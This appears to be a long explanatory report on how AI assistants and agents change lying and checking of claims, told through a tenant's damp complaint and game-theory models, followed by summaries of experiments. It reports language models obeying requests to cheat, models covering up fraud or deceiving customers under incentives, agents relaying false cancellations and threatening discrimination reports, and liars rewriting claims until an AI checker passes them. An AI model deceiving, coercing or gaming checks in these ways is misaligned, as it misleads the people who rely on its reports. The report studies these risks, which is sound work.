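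The landlord could lose less by committing to a checking rate in advance. In the mixed equilibrium it loses an average of £20 per claim, either by checking or by accepting some false claims. Avenhaus also analyses an inspector who announces a policy in advance and credibly sticks to it, and finds that the other side then obeys the rules. If the landlord could commit itself to checking slightly more than 10% of claims, lying would never be worthwhile, and the checks would cost about £2 per claim. But once everyone is honest, each check looks like a waste of money, and a manager who needs savings will want to cut them. A regulator that requires the checks and publishes how many took place would make the commitment easier to believe.

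### What people can learn from words alone

People never formally check most claims, so they judge them by what the message says and what it took to send. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it takes no money or effort and nobody can verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative, but Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender whose interests partly conflict with the receiver's will convey only the rough category the truth falls into.

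For example, suppose damp can have any severity from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and each tenant wants the landlord to treat it as 10 points worse than it is. A report such as "47" is useless, because everyone would add to the true figure. But tenants can still convey some information by saying "minor" for anything below 30 and "serious" for the rest. The landlord takes "minor" to mean 15 on average and "serious" to mean 65. A tenant at exactly 30 wants to be treated as a 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so she gains nothing by switching words. Tenants below 30 prefer "minor" and those above it prefer "serious". If tenants wanted to add 25 points or more, no words would carry any information.

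An AI assistant changes little here, because lying was already as easy as telling the truth. It does more damage where something used to deter lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a deterrent to Sobel and Crawford's model. It might be the risk of an audit, the work of faking evidence or a dislike of lying. When the deterrent is very strong, people tell almost the whole truth. As it weakens, they exaggerate more, and more of them make the same extreme claim.

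Readers in Kartik's model know about the exaggeration and discount it, so they aren't systematically fooled. But honest people then have to exaggerate too, because a tenant who accurately reports moderate damp will seem to have a mild case. In the inspection game, if AI saves a dishonest tenant £30 worth of effort, the gain from an undetected lie rises to £130 and the loss from a detected one falls to £870. The landlord then has to check 13% of claims instead of 10%, but can manage only 12%.

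### When effort stops being costly

Effort can make a message believable even if nobody reads it for its content. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how with an example about education. In it, half the applicants for a job produce work worth 1 and the other half produce work worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. A level y of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2, and it doesn't improve their work.

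Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least y\* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers skip the education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, so y\* must be above 1. More productive workers get it if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1, so y\* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, but only because the education costs less productive workers more.

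Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, apply this reasoning to AI that reduces mental effort. If AI lets everyone do a task with the same small effort, doing it no longer distinguishes people. If AI halves the effort each person needs, some difference remains. In Spence's example, if both costs are halved, the employer has to ask for between 2 and 4 units instead of between 1 and 2. If the employer kept an old requirement of 1.5 units, everybody would meet it. Institutions that judge people by written work might therefore recover some of its value as a signal by asking for more, but only if AI still helps strong candidates more than weak ones or leaves the work easier for them.

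Suppose writing a letter of complaint takes time worth £30 to every tenant, and a repair is worth £100 to someone with serious damp and £10 to someone with a small stain. Only the first tenant writes, so the landlord can take a letter as a sign of a serious problem. If an assistant reduces the time to £1 worth, both write, and the landlord can no longer tell from a letter which home needs attention first. But even before assistants, relying on letters was unfair to people with serious damp who didn't complain because they wrote slowly or had no free evening.

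Losing a signal can even save money. If Spence's two groups were the same size, an employer who couldn't tell them apart would pay everyone 1.5. This is more than either group keeps after paying for education in the separating equilibrium, so both would prefer to have no signal. The loss is more serious when the receiver has to treat people differently, as a landlord does when deciding whose wall to inspect first. Employers' records can show how much less useful written applications have become as signals.

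Wojtowicz and DeDeo also discuss proof of knowledge, in which people show that they know something by doing what would be very hard without that knowledge. Questions work better than a prepared statement, because the statement would have to answer every possible question in advance. A landlord who doubts a polished letter can call the tenant and ask which room smelled first, or what she moved away from the wall. That restores some of the lost information, as long as the tenant answers without her assistant.

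### Evidence that people choose to show

When people can withhold evidence but not falsify it, the theory is much more encouraging. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that others should then be able to infer what silent people are withholding. Suppose inspectors give every flat a score from 1 to 5, and landlords may publish the true score or nothing. If all the landlords stayed silent, applicants would assume an average of 3, so landlords with a 4 or 5 would publish. The silent flats would then average 2, so landlords with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and landlords with a 2 would also publish. Only landlords with a 1 would stay silent, so applicants would know that any unpublished score was a 1.

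People are less suspicious than this argument requires. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports an experiment in which 324 people played 45 rounds of a game. Senders could disclose or hide a number from 1 to 5, and receivers guessed the number. Senders disclosed a 4 or 5 about 95% of the time, but most of those with a 2 hid it, which helped them because receivers guessed too high. Behaviour reached the predicted outcome only in a group whose members swapped roles and learned the true number after every round. Giving players general statistics about disclosure late in the session did not have the same effect.

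An AI assistant might partly make up for people's lack of suspicion when information is withheld. It could ask every landlord for the inspection report and use thousands of earlier cases to judge what a refusal is likely to mean. The same reasoning could hurt a tenant who withholds her assistant's log because it contains private messages, since the landlord might conclude that she is hiding a lie.

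The argument also fails if the evidence is easy to fake. A photograph of a dry wall is worth publishing only if applicants believe that it shows the wall. In Kartik's model, when interests conflict strongly, communication ranges from full disclosure when lying is very difficult or risky to no information when it is easy and safe. AI could therefore make some kinds of evidence uninformative by making them easy to fake, while signed records and physical inspections stay as hard to fake as before.

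### Skipping checks because everyone else does

The landlord in the inspection game bears the consequences of its own mistakes. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) considers what happens when people who use AI share the consequences of its errors. Hila describes five ways of using AI, from treating its output as a prompt for one's own reasoning to accepting it with hardly any scrutiny. People move between them as they notice errors, gain or lose trust, and get tired of checking.

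Hila argues that reasonable choices by individuals can add up to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each person does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, yet everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Hila gives the payoffs only as symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose two landlords share a database of repair records. Checking an AI-written record costs the landlord who does it £3 and saves each landlord £2 in later mistakes. If both check, each gains £1. If neither does, each gains nothing. If only one checks, that landlord loses £1 and the other gains £2. Each landlord is therefore better off not checking, whatever the other does, so both stop.

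The result depends on who suffers from the mistakes. If checking saved a landlord £4 of its own money, it would check regardless of what the other did, and there would be no dilemma. A tenant who could lose her case over a wrong date has a similar reason to read the letter. The same is true of the inspection game, because L is the loss to whoever decides whether to check. If the landlord bore only £100 of the £400 loss and others bore the rest, the equilibrium share of false claims would rise from 5% to 20%.

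Hila also offers an explanation for why people might not go back. In this model, the value of delegating to AI is the quality of the result divided by the effort, plus a benefit that grows as more people work the same way. For example, if quality falls from 10 to 6 while effort stays at 2, the first part falls from 5 to 3. If the benefit of working like everyone else rises from 0 to 3, the total rises from 5 to 6, so each user finds delegating more valuable even though the work is worse.

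This trap is one of three outcomes that Hila considers plausible. In another, a minority keep checking, which stops the rest from becoming completely uncritical. In the third, institutions require people to document where their material came from and enforce this with audits and penalties. Hila does not fit the model to data, so it can't be used to judge which outcome is more likely. It does identify what to look for, which is whether people check less when their colleagues do and whether those who skip checks suffer the consequences of the errors.

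### Errors that accumulate and errors that overlap

Claims can also be distorted when nobody lies. In the damp complaint, the tenant's words might pass through her assistant, the landlord's agent, the case tracker, a summary of the file, the ombudsman's sorting system and a briefing for the caseworker. If each of these six relays preserves the meaning of 97% of claims, and their errors are independent, only about 83% of claims (0.97 to the sixth power) arrive intact, even though each system looks reliable when tested alone. For 95% to arrive intact, each relay would need to preserve the meaning of about 99.1%.

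This calculation assumes that nobody corrects a mistake and that each relay is equally likely to damage any claim. If all six relays damaged the same 3% of letters because those letters were ambiguous, 97% would still arrive intact. Under the original assumption about damage, attaching the original would raise the share of correct claims to about 92% if the caseworker opened it in half the cases and corrected any changes.

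Two AI checkers catch fewer false claims between them when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each misses 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of false claims. In general, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is r, both miss a share m² + r·m(1 − m). At a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. If the checkers are identical, both miss 10%, and adding more copies would not reduce that share. Experiments can measure how much real models' errors overlap.

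The overlap matters even more when liars can prepare. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) let the violator choose the method least likely to be detected. A dishonest tenant with access to the landlord's checking model could do this by rewriting a claim until it passed. That checker would then catch none of the lies she sent, and the landlord would have to rely on a second checker that she couldn't test. If the two checkers' errors were independent, the second would still catch 90% of her lies, and the landlord would need to check about 11% of claims to deter her. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would catch only 45%, and the landlord would need to check 22%. If the two checkers were identical, no amount of checking would deter her.

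### The quantities that decide the outcome

The landlord who can check 12 of every 100 claims can tolerate only small changes in these quantities. The table shows how far each one could move, with the others held at their starting values, before lying became worthwhile.

| Quantity to measure | Limit before lying pays |
|---|---|
| Number of claims | 1.2 times the starting number |
| Cost of a check, on a budget of £240 per 100 original claims | £24 |
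| Gain from an undetected lie | About £123 |
| Penalty for a detected lie | About £733 |
| Share of detected liars whom the landlord can trace | About 81% |
| Share of false claims that a check catches | About 83% |
| Correlation between two checkers' misses, when liars can test their claims on one of them | About 0.07 |

In this example, the share of the loss that falls on whoever decides whether to check affects the amount of lying but not deterrence. Relay fidelity and signal value also need to be measured separately, because a landlord who deterred every deliberate lie could still receive the wrong date or be unable to tell which of 270 letters describes the worst damp.

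## Experiments with people who lie, read and check with AI help

Most people don't lie whenever it pays, although the inspection game assumes that tenants do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people ten chances to lie for money without a penalty. About 95% of those who made their own reports told the truth every time, but far fewer were honest when a machine reported for them.

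### Making claims through a machine

The researchers used a standard test of honesty in which participants watch a die roll on a screen, report the number and earn that many cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so telling the truth earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple program. The researchers varied how people instructed the program.

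| Who reported, and on what instructions | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant, in person | About 95% |
| A program, following a rule the participant wrote for each number | About 75% |
| A program, trained on example reports the participant picked | About 50% |
| A program, following a dial the participant set between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions to a machine spare people the discomfort of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can get false reports without explicitly asking for them. The tenant who asks her assistant to get the landlord to fix the damp is also setting a goal and leaving the wording to a machine.

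The 15% figure partly reflects how the researchers scored the dial, which had seven settings. They counted anyone who chose a setting other than full accuracy as cheating, even if it was only one notch away. But the main results held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead, and again in a second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated whichever type of instruction was on offer, so the dial does not seem to have attracted extra people who wanted to cheat.

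The results were milder when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they usually do with today's assistants. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a chatbot, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with written rules. People did not clearly ask for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human. Some only hinted at it, such as a participant quoted in Scientific American who told the agent to do the right thing but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

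People and machines differed much more in whether they obeyed. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted. Across the die-roll task and a later tax task, people obeyed about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of these requests and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%.

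Of the 390 principals, 55 (14%) asked the chatbot to cheat as much as possible. With human agents, about 4 to 6 of every 100 principals would have ended up with completely dishonest reports, compared with about 14 with one of the more obedient models. An obedient model could therefore roughly triple the number of such reports even if nobody became more willing to lie. A human agent's refusal acts as a check before the claim is sent, with no effort from the landlord, who loses that check when an AI system replaces the agent.

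Warnings to the models helped, but the practical ones helped least. After a general reminder about fairness and integrity, three of the four models still mostly obeyed requests to cheat. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's request. People who want to cheat won't add such a ban themselves, so the software would have to add a suitable one for each type of claim.

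The same team repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60% of requests to declare nothing, which was less than in the die-roll task but still more than people did. This time principals asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from people. On average, they wanted a chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. No outside team seems to have published a replication of the comparison between rules, examples and goals, so the large differences in the table come from one group's work.

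Tests of other models suggest that obedience depends heavily on the model and the request. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits, which in the scenario meant covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven always did. Four resisted, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had obeyed nearly every request to cheat at dice. A model's refusal to hide a violent crime is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to move a date in a complaint.

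An institution's agent may also have a reason to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models in the role of a company's customer-service agent. The researchers first confirmed that the model knew what a customer was owed, then gave the model an incentive to deny it. Confirming this first separates lies from ignorance, which is difficult with a real landlord's chatbot. The amount of deception varied substantially between model families and between subjects, and further training aimed at honesty reduced it.

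Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people acted through artificial agents in a game where everyone in a group may lose if its members contribute too little. Those players share an interest in a good outcome, whereas someone who cheats at dice gains at the experimenters' expense. The paper also cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. A landlord who uses software to take all complaints might therefore receive more false ones, even from tenants who write their own complaints.

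### Reading messages that a machine may have written

A reader who could recognise AI-written text would at least know when to ask the sender whether they meant it, but readers are bad at recognising it. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, people judged Japanese texts written by humans and by seven language models. Participants recognised Claude 3.5's texts most often, yet only 56.8% correctly attributed them to AI. Only 31.5% correctly attributed the human-written texts to a human, and the rest suspected AI or could not decide. A landlord who judged tenants' messages this way would doubt many tenants who had written every word themselves.

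Detecting that AI wrote a claim also does little to establish whether the claim is true, since an assistant can describe real damp and a tenant can invent damp unaided. It matters more whether readers can still tell true claims from false ones. Suppose readers believe 80 of 100 true claims and 50 of 100 false ones. After hearing a lot about AI fakes, they believe 60 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones. The gap is still 30 points, so they have become more suspicious without becoming better judges. If they still believed 80 of the true claims but only 30 of the false ones, they would have improved. An experiment that shows people only false claims can't distinguish these cases, because belief in false claims falls from 50 to 30 in both.

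Research on disclosure mostly measures trust, which can rise or fall when people use AI. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) summarises two earlier findings. AI-suggested replies made people trust their conversation partners more, perhaps because the suggestions were more positive in tone. But people may judge a message less favourably when they believe that AI helped to write it. A sender therefore has a reason to use AI without disclosing it.

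An AI label can matter even when no AI is involved. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants bargained under AI labels although no artificial agent took part. Any disadvantage in such a design comes from what people think of AI rather than from anything an AI did.

Naming the system can also divide readers politically. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) tested reactions to fact-checks by Grok, the chatbot built into X, and by Perplexity, an AI search service. When participants knew which system had produced the check, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Disclosure gave these readers accurate information about the source, but also a reason to judge the check by something other than its evidence.

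These results give more support to the fear that AI makes readers suspicious of honest people than to the fear that it makes readers worse at spotting false claims. To test the second fear, researchers would have to measure the same readers' belief in both true and false claims as AI-written messages became more common.

### Checking with AI

The optimistic forecast is that AI will make claims easy to check. Forethought describes a possible future in which finding out the truth is easier than lying. Some of the best evidence for this comes from trials of AI fact-checking.

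*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these trials, in which 961 people judged news claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. One group received an AI-written verdict with its sources, and another explored evidence with the AI system before deciding. Some people searched on their own, and a control group read unrelated news.

| Help received | Correct with this help | Correct on new claims ten days later, without AI |
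|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration with AI | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

AI help added about 25 percentage points compared with unrelated news and about 11 compared with searching alone. These large gains came from ordinary people using a system in a browser, which is closer to what a tenant has than an expert team is.

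Ten days later, without the AI system, both AI groups had lost their gains and did no better on new claims than people who had only read the news. The people who had searched for themselves did much better, but only 46% of them came back, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. The researchers also added the self-search group in a later phase instead of randomly assigning people to all four groups from the start, so some of its advantage may reflect who joined and who stayed. The comparison between the AI groups and the news group is more reliable, and it suggests that the AI checked claims for people without teaching them how to do it themselves.

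Churina and colleagues also cite a month-long study by Rani and colleagues, in which AI dialogue improved people's accuracy at first, but their unaided accuracy had fallen four weeks later. Only 67 people completed the study. Losing the skill may matter little if AI checking is always available and usually right, but it would matter more if people had to judge whether the AI checker was wrong.

The claims in the *Althea* trial were also unusually easy to look up. They came from fact-checking organisations and the rumour-checking site Snopes. The system could search for existing professional fact-checks, so part of its accuracy may have come from work people had already done. Nobody has published a fact-check of when the damp in flat 12 began, so the 84% is weak evidence of how well AI could check the tenant's date.

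*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes a field trial on X, where conditions were less controlled. X's Community Notes lets users add context to misleading posts, and a note becomes public only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Li and Bakker had an AI system write 1,614 notes and compared them with 1,332 that people wrote on the same set of posts. More than 42,000 users rated the notes.

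Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 100. The advantage was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme, and when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. In these paired comparisons, the two notes got the same rating 71% of the time, the AI note did better 15.8% of the time, and the human note did better about 13% of the time.

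Raters praised the AI notes for their sources and neutral language, though a note rated helpful can still be false. Raters marked the note as incorrect in about 24% of the less favourable ratings of AI notes and 23% of those of human notes, which was not a significant difference. They were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary (36.6%, compared with 25.7% for human notes), often because the system had corrected a joke or an opinion.

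AI notes have since become a large part of the system. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed publicly, using only 22% of the ratings. It needed about a quarter as many ratings per public note as other writers did, largely because the software filters out or deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. Miller and colleagues work for X's Community Notes team, but the ratings are public and outsiders can examine them.

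The optimistic forecast depends on this kind of time saving, in which people still decide which notes appear but spend less time on poor ones. However, the software learns from past ratings which notes people will approve, so it could also learn to write false notes that look convincing. The raters remain a useful check only if they notice errors that the software has not learned to make acceptable to them.

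People also ask AI for verdicts directly. Renault and colleagues collected 1.67 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. In a sample, Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. For comparison, the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its developer interface did better than the public bot. Reading AI fact-checks also made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

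Such a service can confirm true claims as well as expose false ones. In *Fact-check?* (2026), Grok judged 51.4% of 19,042 posts to be true, counting only posts on which it gave a clear verdict. A tenant may want an AI checker both to support her honest claim and to catch the landlord's false one.

### When the AI verdict is wrong

A checker's own accuracy is a poor estimate of what its users will believe, because they may trust it at the wrong times. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an experiment with an early chatbot that correctly identified 90% of false political headlines. Its help did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. People believed true headlines less when the chatbot wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more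 when it was unsure about them. Newer systems perform better in trials such as *Althea*.

People can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect lies with help from an AI model. Their score was the chance that a randomly chosen lie would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth, so guessing scores 0.50 and perfect judgement scores 1. The better model scored 0.90 alone, but people using it scored 0.76. People using a poor model, which scored 0.54 alone, scored 0.57. They followed the models enough for the poor one to leave them near chance, but too little to get the full benefit of the better one. One problem was that people dismissed the model when it confidently and correctly accused someone of lying.

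A landlord who ignores a correct accusation pays a false claim. Accepting a wrong accusation means calling an honest tenant a liar, and people may reasonably hesitate more over that mistake. A measure that weights both mistakes equally would count some of that caution as bad judgement.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A second AI checker could catch the first one's errors only if the two fail on different claims. In the earlier example, lying became worthwhile once the correlation between two checkers' misses rose above about 0.07. None of these trials measured that correlation, though several give partial evidence about it.

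Churina and colleagues compared five tools on ten claims. Perplexity rated a viral hoax true, while Althea, ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode correctly rejected it, so asking a second AI system would have exposed the error. But two of the ten claims were partly true, and every tool rated them simply true or false, so a second tool would not have helped. Ten claims are far too few to estimate how often either case occurs, but they show that tools can disagree about one claim and still make the same mistake on another.

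Accuracy figures don't show how much two systems' errors overlap. If Grok and Perplexity had rated the same posts and matched the fact-checkers at the rates that Renault and colleagues found, the share of posts on which both disagreed with the fact-checkers could have been anywhere from 0% to 42%. To measure the overlap, researchers have to compare the systems claim by claim, against an answer that neither system supplied. *Fact-check?* makes part of this comparison. Perplexity reached a clear answer on 167 of the claims that Grok had called mixed, and judged 100 of them accurate. These results show that the systems disagreed, but not which one was right.

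In the die-roll experiment, three of the four models refused only 2% of requests to cheat as much as possible, and the fourth refused 21%. All four would have obeyed at least 73% of the requests, even if no two models ever refused the same one. A landlord whose tenants used different assistants therefore could not count on the assistants to stop such lies. The models in that experiment are older, though, and the four models that resisted in *I must delete the evidence* suggest that choosing the right model can matter a great deal.

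On X, versions of Grok write the AI notes, screen them before submission and answer users who ask whether a post is true. Several verdicts from Grok could therefore be one opinion repeated. The human raters are a more independent check, which is a reason to keep them even if the AI notes get better ratings than notes written by people.

### What a short task leaves out

The most anyone could gain by lying in the die-roll task was 25 cents. A tenant with £5,000 at stake has more reason to lie but also more to lose, so the experiment can't show whether she would be more or less honest. The participants also didn't face inspectors or meet the same person again, so the task isolates temptation from the penalties and reputations that normally restrain it.

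It also leaves open how much people would delegate. After trying the task, 74% of the principals in the studies of human agents and chatbots said they would prefer to do it themselves in future. If people delegate more anyway because it is convenient, the total number of false claims could rise even if the rate of dishonesty stays the same. Köbis and colleagues add that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which could make the extra lies easier to catch.

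Trials of checking have the opposite problem, because the experimenters supply plenty of errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 30% of the AI answers that participants checked were wrong on average. *Show me the evidence* (2026) balanced correct and incorrect AI predictions. Researchers need many errors to measure checking in a short test, but someone who finds mistakes in nearly a third of the answers has good reason to keep looking. If only one answer in 100 were wrong, people would probably check less and miss a larger share of the errors.

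A trial that gives some people an AI checker also can't show what happens when everyone has one. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites preliminary evidence linking the launch of the Grok and Perplexity bots on X to lower use of Community Notes. Each user could get a better answer today, but if AI answers discourage people from writing and rating notes, later AI systems will have fewer independent human checks to draw on.

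Some effects appear only when people can choose whom to deal with. Huq and colleagues had 711 people discuss political topics in small online groups, over four rounds of three minutes, and let them switch groups. AI suggestions based only on a user's own position largely failed to change the separation between opposing camps. Suggestions also based on the other members' views reduced it, even though many participants used few or none of the suggestions. Telling people to communicate in the same way had no detectable effect on the separation. A study of single conversations would have missed this change in who talked to whom, and therefore in whose claims people could question. But the participants were anonymous and the whole session took about half an hour, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

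## Tests in which AI agents deal with one another for different people

Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, found that agents acting for different people often failed to arrange a meeting, even when all the agents were honest. This task should be easy, because everyone wants the meeting to happen and nobody has to prove that something happened in the past.

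### Honest agents that fail to agree

In one task, students' agents each asked Professor Alvarez's agent for a 30-minute meeting. In the other, the professor's agent had to find one time for a staff meeting with teaching assistants. One to seven students or assistants took part. Each agent managed the calendar of the person it represented, and few slots suited everyone. A run succeeded if the agents agreed on the times and kept all earlier commitments. A single agent with access to every calendar could have solved either task.

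The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents. Either all the agents used GPT-5.4, or one of them, usually the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how many runs out of ten succeeded for the staff meeting.

| How the agents communicated | 3 assistants, all GPT-5.4 | 5 assistants, all GPT-5.4 | 3 assistants, one agent on Claude | 5 assistants, one agent on Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
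| Separate conversations, each with its own memory | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate conversations, one shared memory | 7 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| One group conversation | 9 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

Claude tended to ask everyone for their free times first. When each conversation had a separate memory, it couldn't combine the answers and sometimes gave different assistants different times. With seven assistants, sharing memory across conversations raised its success rate from 0% to 90%. Ten runs are enough to establish a change that large, but the difference between six and eight successes could easily be due to chance.

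The agents also sent many unnecessary messages. Two GPT-5.4 agents arranging a meeting between one student and the professor exchanged more than 100 messages because they kept thanking each other after booking it. Group conversations needed far fewer messages, but the agents talked over one another because each began its reply before seeing the latest message.

The professor's agent usually gave students individual meetings in the order they asked. It turned later students away even when moving an earlier meeting would have made room. A student turned away like this would wrongly conclude that the professor had no time, although nobody had lied. To explain such failures, Chugh and colleagues relied partly on an AI system that summarised the message logs, and a person checked selected findings against the original logs.

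### Lies that agents pass on

The researchers then replaced one honest agent with a faulty or malicious one. In the test closest to the damp complaint, an agent falsely told another that a commitment in its principal's calendar had been cancelled. The models refused direct requests to lie, but when a dishonest principal presented the cancellation as fact, the agent passed it on.

The receiving agent often deleted the real commitment and booked the liar's meeting, sometimes after noting that it had not verified the cancellation. The lie worked in every run where all the agents used GPT-5.4 and in 20% to 30% of runs with Claude. But the researchers had refined the lie on GPT-5.4, so a version written for Claude might have worked more often.

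A model's refusal to lie therefore gives less protection than the die-roll experiments might suggest. An agent that reports a die roll knows the true number, but a tenant's assistant usually has only the tenant's word for when the damp began. The receiving agent has to do the checking. In the case of the cancelled meeting, it could have asked the other party to that meeting. In one run where the lie failed, the professor's agent asked for verification and offered another time.

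Other attacks needed no false statement about the calendar:

- One assistant's agent kept making excuses. The professor's agent often cancelled the staff meeting after booking it, or left it unbooked while waiting for the professor to decide. Nobody had told the agents how many people were enough or who could postpone.
- A student's agent threatened to report the professor for discrimination unless it got a particular slot. In some runs the professor's agent gave way.
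- Several students' agents each asked about a different weekday. The professor's agent named the events in the calendar in every run, so the students could combine the answers to learn about the professor's week.

No single conversation in the last case looked suspicious. A landlord's agent would have the same difficulty noticing that 20 tenants had coordinated their complaints if each complaint was plausible by itself.

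### Proposed defences

Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", software that would sit between an agent and everyone else's agents. It would have five layers.

| Layer | What it would do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Sign messages so that recipients can confirm which agent sent them and for whom | Impersonation |
| Communication | Deliver group messages in order and settle who speaks next | Agents talking over one another |
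| Personal firewall | Compare messages with the principal's rules and the sender's authority | Threats and unverified cancellations |
| Shared norms | Set rules for a task, such as how many people are enough for a meeting | Stalling and endless thanks |
| Institutions | Keep signed records, investigate, and withdraw access from offenders | Lies and collusion that one agent can't detect |

The identity and communication layers would block some bad messages. The firewall and the norms would help agents detect other bad messages as they arrive, and institutions would investigate any that got through. For the damp complaint, a norm might require an inspection record before a landlord's agent could say what caused the damp.

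The researchers haven't tested the harness. They expect it to slow agents down, because agents would have to take turns and the firewall would check each message. The firewall would also use a language model to judge content, so it might miss the same lies as the agent it protects. The researchers leave open who would write the rules and decide the penalties.

Better models might still fix many of the failures that involve no deception, such as agents endlessly thanking each other. They would help less with lies about authority. A course instructor's agent is allowed to announce a new deadline and a student's is not, but the wording of an announcement doesn't show whether the sender has that authority. Checking this requires a reliable record of who is allowed to do what.

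### Whether agents say what their principals think

An agent can also misstate the views of the person it represents when nobody intends to deceive, which would be a serious fault if every citizen had an AI delegate. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies a public website where agents debate for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join debates without asking the user, write an opinion from the notes and rank proposed joint statements. At the time of the study, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates.

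The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where texts with the same meaning score close to 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their general notes averaged 0.745. When the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic, the average was 0.649. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity probably isn't peculiar to one model. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is".

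Similarity is only indirect evidence of misrepresentation, because users may really agree. The people who were interviewed may also have had more distinctive views, and they supplied only 33 opinions, compared with 766 from general notes. But 36 people are very unlikely to have chosen the same opening words. Having more notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Counting those 54 opinions as 54 people's views would probably overstate their independent support.

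Users could correct their agents, and a weekly email pointed out the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Even when a correction changed an agent's notes, the opinions it had already posted in other debates did not change, so a user whose agent had done more would have more to find and fix.

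Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked people directly whether their agents had represented them well. They recruited 746 people in the United States to divide budgets between priorities in AI policy. Each participant tried three methods in random order:

- speaking for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents
- giving an interview to an agent that then spoke for them
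- giving an interview to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone

When participants compared the methods on a 10-point scale, they gave average satisfaction scores of 7.6 to direct discussion, 6.9 to agents and 6.1 to the single system. By these scores, agents closed only a little over half of the gap between the single system and direct discussion. The researchers' summary gives a figure of 68%, which is based on a questionnaire participants answered after each method. Participants rated being represented by an agent about as fair as speaking for themselves.

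They also generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. This is better evidence than the similarity scores because it comes from the people being represented. But all of the agents had just interviewed their principals about the topic, so the study can't show how well the agents would have done from general notes. The Habermolt results suggest they might have done worse. If so, a tenant's assistant that asked her when she first noticed the problem would probably write a more faithful letter than one that searched her photos.

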